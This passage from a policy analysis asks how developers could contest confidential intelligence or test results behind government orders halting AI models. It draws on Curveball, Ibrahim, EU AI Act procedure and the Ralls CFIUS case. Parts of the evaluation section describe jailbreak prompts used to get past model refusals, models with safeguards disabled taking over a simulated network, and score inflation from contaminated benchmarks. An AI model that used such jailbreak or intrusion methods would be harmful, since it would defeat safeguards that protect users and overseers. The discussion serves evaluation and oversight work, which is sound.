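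| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

An analyst's confidence level describes the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not how likely the event is. An analyst with a dozen good sources who disagree might put a theft at roughly even odds with high confidence. Another analyst with one unchecked source might give the same odds with low confidence, and could easily revise them after the next report. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader who sees "high confidence" and "likely" together may remember only that the agency was sure.

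The directive does not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies use them inconsistently. An official who reads "moderate confidence" should ask what the agency means by it.

The directive also doesn't cover everything that might lead to a halt order. It excludes purely law-enforcement information. A company's tip to a policy official, such as the Amazon report, is not an intelligence assessment, so the official can act on it without an analyst having graded the source.

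### Why a shared origin matters

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases where a model might be dangerous, it really is dangerous in 100, so the prior chance is 10%. Suppose a source reports danger 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. That gives 80 correct reports and 180 false alarms, so about 31% of the 260 reports are correct.

If a second source is equally reliable and independent, meaning that one source's mistakes do not make the other's more likely, both sources report danger in 64 of the 100 real cases (80% of 80) and in 36 of the 900 others (20% of 180). When both report danger, the chance that it is real is therefore 64%.

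The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. Each independent report multiplies them by 4, since 80% is four times 20%, so the first report raises them to 4 to 9 and the second to 16 to 9. But if the second report merely repeats the first, it would have arrived whether or not the danger was real, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%.

In the directive's terms, an analyst who misses the shared origin will call the danger "likely" when it is "unlikely". Even a suspicion of a shared origin matters a great deal. If there is a 50% chance that the second report is only a copy, the probability of danger given both reports is 40%. The source's motives matter too. If the source is a rival who would raise a false alarm 40% of the time, rather than 20%, the probability given a single report falls to 18%.

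If the agency withholds the record of where each report came from, the developer learns only that two agencies have reported the danger. It can deny that the danger exists, but it has no basis for arguing that both reports rely on the same person. A judge who reads both reports with the source details blacked out can't tell either, because the 31% file and the 64% file look the same. The agency could often solve this by stating how many people originally supplied the information and whether any of them relied on another, which seldom identifies anyone. But the agencies may have to investigate to find this out, since they also hide their sources from each other.

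### Curveball

The intelligence on Iraq's biological weapons shows how much can depend on one person. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. According to Prados's *The Record on Curveball* (2007), a collection of declassified documents and commentary, he spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated his statements into German, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency then translated the German into English.

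The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush created to examine the failure, reported in 2005 that the DIA's human-intelligence service sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. Its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought checking him was the analysts' job. The Germans would not let the Americans question him.

In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed the evidence on mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", but three other people had supplied only one report each. The DIA had already warned that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story in 2003. The estimate misled readers in much the same way as circular reporting does, although the four sources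 were different people. At the invented rates above, five independent reports would raise a 10% probability of danger to 99%, whereas a hundred reports from one man should raise it to only a little above 31%.

Analysts also explained away evidence against Curveball's account. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. In a memorandum, the CIA treated years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the plants were well hidden. It is hard to see what evidence could then have shown that the plants did not exist, which is why an official should decide what would count against a report before seeing the results of a check.

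Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports after he could not explain the wall. The commission blamed poor checking of the source, analysts who too readily believed what fitted their theories, and managers who failed to pass on doubts. It also criticised the estimate's use of "credible" to mean that his account was technically plausible, because ordinary readers took the word to mean that he was reliable. According to the commission, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, he even influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the public still could not tell whether White House pressure had caused the problem, so bad technique may be only part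 of the explanation.

### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

An error can also get into a secret file without anyone lying. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University when an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, nominated her for several government watchlists in November 2004. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described his mistake in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014). The form listed six databases, and agents were supposed to tick those in which the subject should *not* appear, but Kelley ticked the ones he wanted. He had meant to have her screened more closely at airports and flagged to consular officers and to Canada and Australia, but he put her on the no-fly list and a border-inspection list instead.

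On 2 January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim, who was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair, and held her for about two hours. Officials soon decided she did not belong on the no-fly list and removed her, but apparently nobody asked Kelley how she had got on it.

The next day a State Department official wrote that a stack of pending visa revocations based on FBI entries, including Ibrahim's, contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official said there was no time to call the agent in each case, so the department would treat the opening of an investigation as a sign in itself that the person might be ineligible. It revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. A week later, an official who handled revocations guessed that she could probably get a new one, and explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later".

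This is circular reporting inside a government. The State Department had learned only that the FBI was interested, but anyone who later searched the databases could find entries from both and mistake them for two separate grounds for suspicion. The court compared such information to "a bad credit report that will never go away".

In March 2005, Ibrahim asked the Transportation Security Administration to review her case. A year later it replied that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, without telling her whether she was on a list. By then she had sued. The government removed her from its main terrorist database in 2006, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May, and the trial record does not explain the last two changes. In 2009 it listed her again, under a secret exception to its usual standard of reasonable suspicion. When she applied for a visa to attend her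 case, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

The government resisted disclosure for years, citing state secrets and other privileges. Judge William Alsup read the disputed documents in private and let it withhold nearly all the classified ones, but in April 2013 he ordered it to release her watchlist history. The federal appeals court's 2019 opinion, posted by the U.S. Department of Justice, describes what followed. On 2 May 2013 the government admitted that it had put her on the no-fly list by mistake, but did not explain how. On 12 September, over the government's objections, her lawyers questioned Kelley under oath and learned about the form. Kelley had not known about his error either.

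At the trial that December, the government's lawyers conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security. Alsup ruled in her favour on 14 January 2014. Applying the *Mathews* test, he noted that the case involved a proven error rather than a risk of one, and he ordered the agencies to correct every record the mistake had affected. He thought the whole decision should be public, according to the court's *Public Notice and Summary of Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), but he kept it sealed until 15 April so that an appeals court could consider the government's request for secrecy.

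To find the mistake, Ibrahim's lawyers needed her watchlist history and an hour or two with the man who had filled in the form, but no classified information. A judge who read only the form would have had little reason to think the agent had meant the opposite of what he ticked. The case is a limited guide to halt orders because it concerned a clerical error about a person rather than a judgment about a technology. Ibrahim was still in the database under the secret exception in 2019, and the public cannot tell whether the government has a good reason for that.

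### Internal challenge teams

An agency that won't show a report to the developer can appoint an internal challenge team to argue that the report is wrong. The team's members did not write the report but can see the sources behind it. They already hold clearances, so the agency need not reveal anything to outsiders. For a halt order, the team would also need someone who knows how AI models behave.

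There is little evidence that such teams help. They are one of several structured analytic techniques, another being the formal comparison of competing hypotheses. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American agencies were using these techniques more but did not systematically evaluate whether they worked. In a pilot study, publications that used the techniques tended to cover a wider range of outcomes and implications, though some left their key assumptions unclear. Considering more possibilities should help analysts, but it doesn't necessarily make them right more often. Careful analysts may also be more likely to use the techniques, which could explain the difference.

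Curveball's case shows how a correct challenge can fail. At a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, colleagues argued informally about him. The head of one group said that nobody had properly vetted him, that his stories had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. She added that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate. The aide who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and played down the doubts in his written summary.

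The WMD Commission found that the criticism became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the agency. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed the doubts to Powell. CIA director George Tenet said that nobody had told him of any concerns until well after the main fighting in Iraq, while a division chief said that he had warned Tenet by telephone the night before Powell's speech. The official who signs the order should therefore receive a challenge team's dissent in the team's own words, rather than a summary by somebody who has already sided with the report.

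### When to act on uncertain intelligence

Sometimes an official should act on a report that is probably wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent if the danger is real, and *C* the harm that halting a safe model would do. On average, a halt does more good than harm if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *p* is 31%, *H* must be more than about 2.2 times *C*. If *p* is 64%, *H* only has to be a little over half of *C*. If the model might help somebody kill thousands of people, either probability justifies a halt. If it might help somebody find minor software flaws, the decision could depend on whether the two reports share an origin.

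Seeking better evidence before acting can also expose the source. If an agency asks a developer for one employee's access records, that employee may guess that a colleague has talked. CIA officers warned in early 2003 that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if anyone identified him, a risk they faced whether or not his story was true.

The harm may also happen while officials wait. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000. Analysts overcorrected for this mistake and became too ready to believe Curveball. Directive 203 therefore instructs analysts to report in time for officials to act, and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong.

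How urgent a halt is depends on what it would prevent. If a foreign service has already copied a model's weights, cutting off the developer's customers won't get them back, and there is usually time to look for a second source. If a group is using the model through ordinary accounts to plan an attack, a few hours may matter. The official can then halt the model before the checks are finished, provided that someone is assigned to finish them by a set date. The State Department set no such date for Ibrahim. It left the issues for her next visa application, which she made more than four years later.

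## Checking a confidential evaluation result

A test result should be easier to check than an intelligence report, because someone can run the test again. But the evaluator may not want to share the test, and a score means little to people who can't see what was tested. Kessler told Congress that assessing models was CAISI's job, so a future halt order could easily be based on a government test that the developer has never seen.

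### What evaluators withhold

Evaluators withhold questions mainly to stop models from training on them. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without getting better at the subject. Overfitting is a real problem, although Scale sells evaluations and so has an interest in tests that only a few organisations hold.

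Some test prompts are jailbreaks, because a tester may have to get past a model's refusals to find out what it can do. Like other jailbreaks, these should usually go to the developer but not to the public. Other prompts only show how the tester gets the best work out of a model. An agency may want to keep those secret so it can reuse them on other companies' models, but that is a weaker reason.

An evaluation result may be kept secret because the model's output is itself dangerous. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes only in general terms the software flaws that an OpenAI model found, because some may still be present in systems that people use. One flaw was in a widely used open-source database, and the model wrote a working exploit for it. This reason for secrecy ends once the software's maintainers have fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix.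 An agency that relied on such an exploit as evidence could then show it to the AI's developer, who could check whether it worked.

### How a score can mislead

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a hacking test on 1 December 2026, along with a long list of the test's weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An official who read only that result might conclude that anyone with either Astra model could break into a well-defended company.

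The conditions make that conclusion doubtful. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and no security staff were watching the network. It had also misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A developer that received only the score could not have known about the router. But AISI also gave caveats that don't favour the developer, saying that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

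AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. This is appropriate for assessing the danger from theft, because thieves who copy a model's weights can often strip out its safeguards. To assess the danger of misuse by ordinary customers, testers should attack the product as the company sells it. A halt order should not cite a test without safeguards as proof that a public product is dangerous.

An official also needs something to compare a score with. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that Zero Energy was hard and that the newer models are more capable, but they don't show whether another company's model could do the same. Anthropic's retest of Fable 5 against weaker models addressed that question. Scale ran about 30 models on DualChem, and they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. An official can therefore see whether a suspect model is unusual. To judge how much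 the model would help a would-be poisoner, the official would also need to know how well people do with a search engine.

Graders make mistakes too, especially when they check only the end of a task. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake along the way, which a grader would find only by reading every step. A hacking test can go wrong in the same way if its grading program checks only for the right password, not how the model got it.

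### What audits have found

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected from an older test in 2024. The model reads a description of a fault in a real program and writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported flaws in at least 82 of 138 problems (59.4%). OpenAI had chosen those 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. Even if all the others were sound, 16% of the whole set would be flawed.

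At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes that used a different name. Anyone can find this mistake by comparing the description with the test, but not from the score alone.

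OpenAI also found an error that could inflate scores. Every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the program's release notes. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the test was unfair to its models, but outsiders can check its examples because the problems are public.

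A private test avoids much of the copying but can still be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps secret, apart from twelve samples and a subset that OpenAI, which funded the work, can see. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but few other people could notice the mistakes because the problems were private.

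A developer should be careful about citing these audits against a halt order, because an audit of a test for dangerous abilities might raise the score. Most of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified made models look less capable than they were. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that FrontierMath scores also rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The audits do support the more modest argument that expert review before a test goes into use leaves enough errors to change a close result.

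### An invented case: 14 passes out of 40

Suppose an agency has a test of 40 hacking tasks and halts any model that passes 12 or more. A model passes 14, and the agency orders its developer to withdraw it. A reviewer later reads the full record of each attempt and finds that in three of the tasks the model did not break into anything, but got the password from a log file that the testers had forgotten to delete. The correct score is 11, so under its own rule the agency should not have halted the model.

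Three mistakes in 40 tasks is an error rate of 7.5%, well below what either audit found. Two mistakes would have left the score at 12 and the halt in place. A developer that knows both the score and the threshold can work out that it needs to find three wrong passes. If the agency says only that the model "exceeded the threshold", the developer can't tell whether it needs to find one wrong pass or twenty. Disclosing both numbers would reveal almost nothing about the questions.

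The reviewer should also check the 26 failures. If two of them should have been scored as passes, the correct score is 13 and the halt stands. The developer has no reason to ask about the failures, and an agency defending its order has little reason to check the passes closely, so neither should choose which answers the reviewer reads.

The model could also have reached the threshold of 12 by luck. If a model has a 25% chance of passing each of 40 tasks, it will pass 10 on average, but 12 or more in about 28% of runs. If the agency runs the test three times and reports the best score, the chance of reaching 12 rises to about 63%. These figures assume that every task is equally uncertain. A model that always passes the same 10 tasks and fails the rest will score 10 every time. The agency can show which case is closer to the truth by repeating the whole test and disclosing every score.

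A model that scores 11 is hardly safer than one that scores 12, and the agency may still have good reason to worry about it. But the agency would then have to defend the halt on those grounds, not on the threshold.

### Rebuttal without releasing the test

An agency can let others check its result without publishing the questions. The table shows which faults each method would find.

| Method | Wrong grading | Unusual settings | A lucky run | Test or threshold changed afterwards |
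|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun by a second body | Only if it grades afresh | If it varies them | Yes | No |
| Joint testing with cleared staff | Yes | Yes | If they repeat the test | No |
| Sample questions | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |
| Neutral expert | Yes | Yes, if the agency kept full logs | Only with a rerun | Only if dated records survive |
| Cryptographic commitment | No | No | No | Yes |

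A rerun by a second body shows whether others can reproduce the result. In the invented case, however, a second laboratory could easily get 14 again if it used the same grading program and the same network, with the log file still there. It should therefore grade the answers itself and try other reasonable settings. It also needs access to the model, and the developer may not want to give the weights to another organisation.

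*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google pilot that tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment, with partners that included the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. This arrangement makes it very hard for the developer to learn the questions, but it would not correct errors in the answer key. The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators relied partly on Google's technology to keep their prompts hidden from Google.

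In joint testing, some of the developer's engineers work beside the government's testers. The engineers need clearances if the test is classified. They may notice a strange setting or a pass that looks too easy. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators during pre-release testing. However, these engineers then know the test questions. The agency can keep them away from training for a time or retire the test, but both options are burdensome. The engineers also can't check an earlier run that led to a halt unless they can read its logs.

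The agency gives up less by releasing sample questions. If it writes new questions of the same kind, the developer can judge their style and difficulty and see how the agency would grade an answer. But an agency will probably release its best work, and a good sample does not prove that the other questions are good. Drawing real questions at random and then retiring them is better. In the invented case, if the agency released five of the 40 tasks at random, the chance of including at least one of the three wrong passes would be about 34%. If it drew the five from the 14 passes, the chance would be 77%. The developer would also need the model's answers to those tasks, since the log file might not appear in the questions.

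A neutral expert, chosen by the two sides or appointed by a court, can read the whole test and every answer and report only the conclusion. This is probably the best way to find the three wrong passes afterwards. The developer has to trust a report it cannot fully check, but it can tell the expert beforehand what to look for, such as passwords in forgotten files. It may be hard to find someone who understands the models well and has not recently worked for a developer or for the agency.

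A cryptographic commitment lets a judge or neutral expert check whether the agency changed the test or lowered the threshold after it saw the score. Before the test, the agency puts the questions, answer key, grading rules, settings and threshold into one file and adds a long random number. It then runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and sends the string to the developer. Nobody can recover the file from the string or, in practice, make a different file that produces the same string. In a later dispute, the judge or expert receives the file, recomputes the string and compares it with the one the developer received.

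The random number stops the developer from guessing the threshold. Without it, the file would hold only a threshold between 0 and 40, and the developer could compute all 41 possible strings and see which one matched.

A match proves that the file existed when the agency sent the string and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the threshold was sensible or that the agency graded the answers correctly, so it wouldn't reveal the three wrong passes. An agency could also commit to five different tests and later produce only the one on which the model looked most dangerous. To prevent this, the agency could number its commitments and account for all of them. It could also make a separate commitment for each question, which would later let it prove that a sample came from the test.

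### Government testing in the United States and Britain

CAISI is AI developers' main point of contact with the American government on testing. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The announcement does not mention any procedure for developers to dispute a result.

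The executive order of 2 June gave the security agencies a larger role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on the classified cyber benchmark, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only one of those they consult. Developers may volunteer a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires protection for the confidential information and intellectual property they hand over, but it creates no right enforceable in court, so a company can't use it to sue for its own result. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme.

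The programme's unpublished terms might give developers some way to contest a result. Forlini (2026) reported that officials reviewed a draft with several companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the terms should cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure.

CAISI has become less open. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open results help other researchers and asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. Associated Press reported that by November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent director, and two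 former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared this would let politics influence its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

When an evaluator publishes its work on one model, it also helps developers whose own results stay secret. They can study how the evaluator grades answers and what settings it uses, then ask better questions about the results they aren't allowed to see. If the evaluator publishes nothing, they have only what it chooses to tell them.

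Britain's AISI still publishes results, and its Zero Energy report includes the faults that weakened its own result. AISI may find candour easier because it tests models but does not license them, so it has no halt order to defend. An American agency that based a halt order on a test with a misconfigured router would have a strong reason to play down the mistake, and secrecy would let it do so.

### The EU procedure

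The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it on its behalf. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a developer that refuses may face a fine. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information.

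Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights taken from an older EU regulation on product safety. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, but this does not give the developer a right to see the test. The Commission must also normally give the developer at least ten working days to comment before it takes the measure. If the matter is too urgent, it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

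The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out more detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also make the developer switch off logging where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. That protects held-out questions, but it leaves the developer with no record of its own, so any later dispute about grading will depend on what the Commission kept.

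When the Commission appoints an outside expert to do the testing, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with the developer, or with other developers, over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it thinks the expert is not independent.

Access to the file comes later, in proceedings that may end in a fine. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can obtain every document cited in them, with confidential parts removed, and has at least 21 days to reply. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the documents on the file in full. They may not tell the developer what the documents contain, and they must report any job they take with the developer or its competitors in the following three years.

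Giving a technical expert access as well as cleared counsel is more useful for checking a test than giving it to counsel alone, since the expert might notice the forgotten log file. But the expert cannot be an employee, and cannot ask the developer's engineers anything that would reveal the documents.

The right of access also has exceptions. The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. An outside evaluator might argue that disclosing a held-out test would cause that kind of harm. The Commission's internal documents are also exempt, but the regulation does not specify whether these include tests written by Commission staff.

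The biggest gap concerns urgent cases. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. A high test score without an apparent breach is not enough. Keeping a model off the market in this way is the closest European equivalent to a halt order, but the developer has no right to see the file until the preliminary findings arrive, so its model could be off the market for months before its experts read the test.

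## What the affected company must be told: lessons from foreign-investment reviews

Under American foreign-investment law, the government could once act against a company without showing it any evidence, a gap much like the one in the EU's interim measures. In 2014 the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote that officials did not have to share even the unclassified basis for blocking a deal, and typically did not. That summer, a company that had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon persuaded an appeals court that the constitution entitled it to more disclosure. Its case is probably the closest American precedent for what a developer could demand after a halt order.

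### How CFIUS reviews a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary, examines deals that could give foreigners control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also covered some smaller investments and some purchases of land near military sites. Most companies notify the committee voluntarily, because the government rarely reopens a deal it has cleared. Some deals involving sensitive technology require a filing. The committee can also start a review itself, even after a deal has closed.

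The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat from each deal, normally within 30 days. The director has no vote or policy role on the committee, which helps to separate the intelligence judgment from the decision about the deal. The committee's regulations divide the risk into the threat (whether the foreign buyer intends and is able to cause harm), the vulnerability (what exposes the American business to that harm) and the consequences. Evidence of the threat is the most likely of the three to be classified, while the company often knows more than the government about the vulnerability.

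If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions, and since 2018 it has been able to suspend a pending deal while it investigates. Only the President can block or unwind a deal. To do so, he must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might act to impair national security, and he must judge that other laws, apart from the emergency-powers act, do not give him adequate authority to address the risk.

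Congress lengthened the timetable in 2018. The table sets the limits beside the dates in the Oregon case.

| Stage | Limit in 2012 | Limit now | The Oregon case, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 30 days | 45 days | Notice on 28 June; interim order on 25 July |
| Investigation | 45 days | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 30 July to 13 September |
| President's decision | 15 days | 15 days | Order on 28 September |

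### Secrecy and judicial review under § 4565

The governing statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4565, bars public disclosure of the information that companies file with the committee and exempts it from freedom-of-information requests. This confidentiality mostly benefits the companies, which have to reveal their ownership, customers and plans.

Courts may not review the President's decision to suspend or block a deal, or the findings behind it. Since 2018, a company challenging an action or finding under the statute must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. If that court decides that it needs classified or otherwise protected information from the administrative record, the government must submit it ex parte and in camera, without showing it to the company, and the court must keep it sealed. The provision doesn't mention cleared counsel or an unclassified summary. If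 the open record is enough to decide the case, the judges don't have to look at the protected material.

### The Oregon wind farms

The facts come from the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. One was the chief financial officer of Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other managed Sany's wind-turbine company. Ralls looked for American sites where it could install Sany turbines and demonstrate them to the industry. In March 2012 it bought four companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for wind farms in north-central Oregon. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) reported that Ralls's property interests were worth $6 million.

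Three of the four sites were within seven miles of restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing practice, and the fourth, Lower Ridge, was inside it. Ralls moved Lower Ridge after the Navy complained about conflicts with low-flying aircraft, but the new site was still in the restricted airspace. The government's lawyers later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines already stood nearby. Ralls claimed there were dozens, if not hundreds, of them in or near the western part of the airspace.

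On 28 June, three months after the purchase, Ralls sent the committee a 25-page notice explaining why it saw no threat to national security. It then answered questions and gave officials a presentation. According to Ralls, nobody told it the committee's main concerns. On 25 July the committee ordered Ralls to stop building, clear its stored goods within five days and stay off the sites. An amended order on 2 August also barred Ralls from selling the companies until it had removed everything, including concrete foundations, and given the committee ten business days to object.

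President Obama's order of 28 September gave Ralls 90 days to sell. It repeated the statute's phrase about "credible evidence" but did not describe the evidence. Neither he nor the committee had shown it to Ralls or let the company reply, and the government did not dispute this.

Ralls had sued about two weeks before the President acted. The district court dismissed the case, reasoning that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the President might undo the purchase, and had passed up the chance to ask for clearance first. The court also considered the procedure fair because Ralls could submit any evidence it liked.

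### What due process required

The appeals court reversed on 15 July 2014. The government had argued that the statute barred the whole suit because the President's choice not to tell Ralls more was itself unreviewable. The court answered that a general ban on review does not cover constitutional claims unless there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant it to. It relied partly on *Ralpho v. Bell*, a 1977 case about compensation for wartime losses in Micronesia. The claimant in that case said that a commission had relied on secret evidence, and the court heard his claim even though the statute made the commission's decisions final. Judges could likewise decide whether Ralls had been given a fair chance to answer, though not whether the company threatened the Navy.

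Ralls had a property interest because it fully owned the four companies under Oregon law. It had not waived its rights by failing to seek clearance first, since the rules let a company file before or after a purchase. The government also could not avoid its duty to follow fair procedure by announcing in advance that it might take property.

The court then applied the *Mathews v. Eldridge* balancing test, as Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, explained. Meetings with officials were not enough, because Ralls could not address concerns that it had never heard. Due process entitled it to:

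1. notice of the action the government intended to take;
2. access to the unclassified evidence on which the government relied;
3. an opportunity to rebut that evidence.

With this information, Ralls could have responded to the officials' specific objection. If they objected only to Lower Ridge, it could have offered to give up that site and keep the other three. If they objected to Sany's turbines, it could have offered to use another manufacturer's. If they objected to foreign ownership near the airspace, it could have asked why its neighbours were allowed to stay. Without the information, Ralls had to guess which response to make.

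JD Supra noted that the ruling did not require the government to disclose classified information. The President did not have to explain his thinking on sensitive security questions, and he could issue the same order after hearing from Ralls. The court also did not order a trial-style hearing with witnesses.

### What Ralls received

On 6 November 2014 the district court ordered the committee to give Ralls the unclassified information and factual findings behind its recommendation. Ralls would then reply in writing, and the committee would send the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a note by the law firm Wiley. On 21 November the government handed over 3,487 pages. Mayer Brown reported on Mondaq that the government claimed executive privilege, which protects some internal government communications, over only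 parts of two documents.

Mayer Brown was surprised by how much the government disclosed. The government had fought for two years to avoid disclosing the file, then released nearly all of the unclassified part in about two weeks, which makes it hard to believe that disclosure would have been impractical in 2012. But the number of pages doesn't show how useful they were. Such a file would normally include the company's own submissions, and the decisive evidence may have been in the classified papers.

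Ralls won access to the unclassified evidence but still had to sell the wind farms. The government had brought a separate action to force the sale, JD Supra reported. The two sides settled in the autumn of 2015, so no court decided whether the committee had properly considered Ralls's reply. According to Sany, the settlement let Ralls transfer the projects to a buyer of its choice, and the committee had no security objection to Ralls's other wind farm purchases.

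### Does a developer have the same right?

Anthropic relied on *Ralls* in its dispute with the Pentagon, and a developer facing a halt order would probably do the same. The developer would first have to show that the order deprived it of liberty or property. A developer owns its model's weights, and American law treats trade secrets as property. A halt order stops the developer from using weights it still owns, much as the interim orders kept Ralls off its own land.

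An export control is a harder case. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan*, a 1904 case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The government could argue that the June directive took nothing from Anthropic except foreign business it had no right to. Anthropic could reply that the directive covered its own employees, and that the company could not obey without also cutting off Americans. This seems the better argument, because officials could foresee that Americans would be cut off. A customer such as Legion would have a weaker claim, because it had a subscription rather than ownership. Mayer Brown noted that the *Ralls* court did not directly decide whether a binding contract would be enough.

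The court's view of waiver should help developers. If a developer releases a model without the voluntary testing in the executive order of 2 June 2026, the government would struggle to argue that the developer had waived its right to see the evidence for a later halt.

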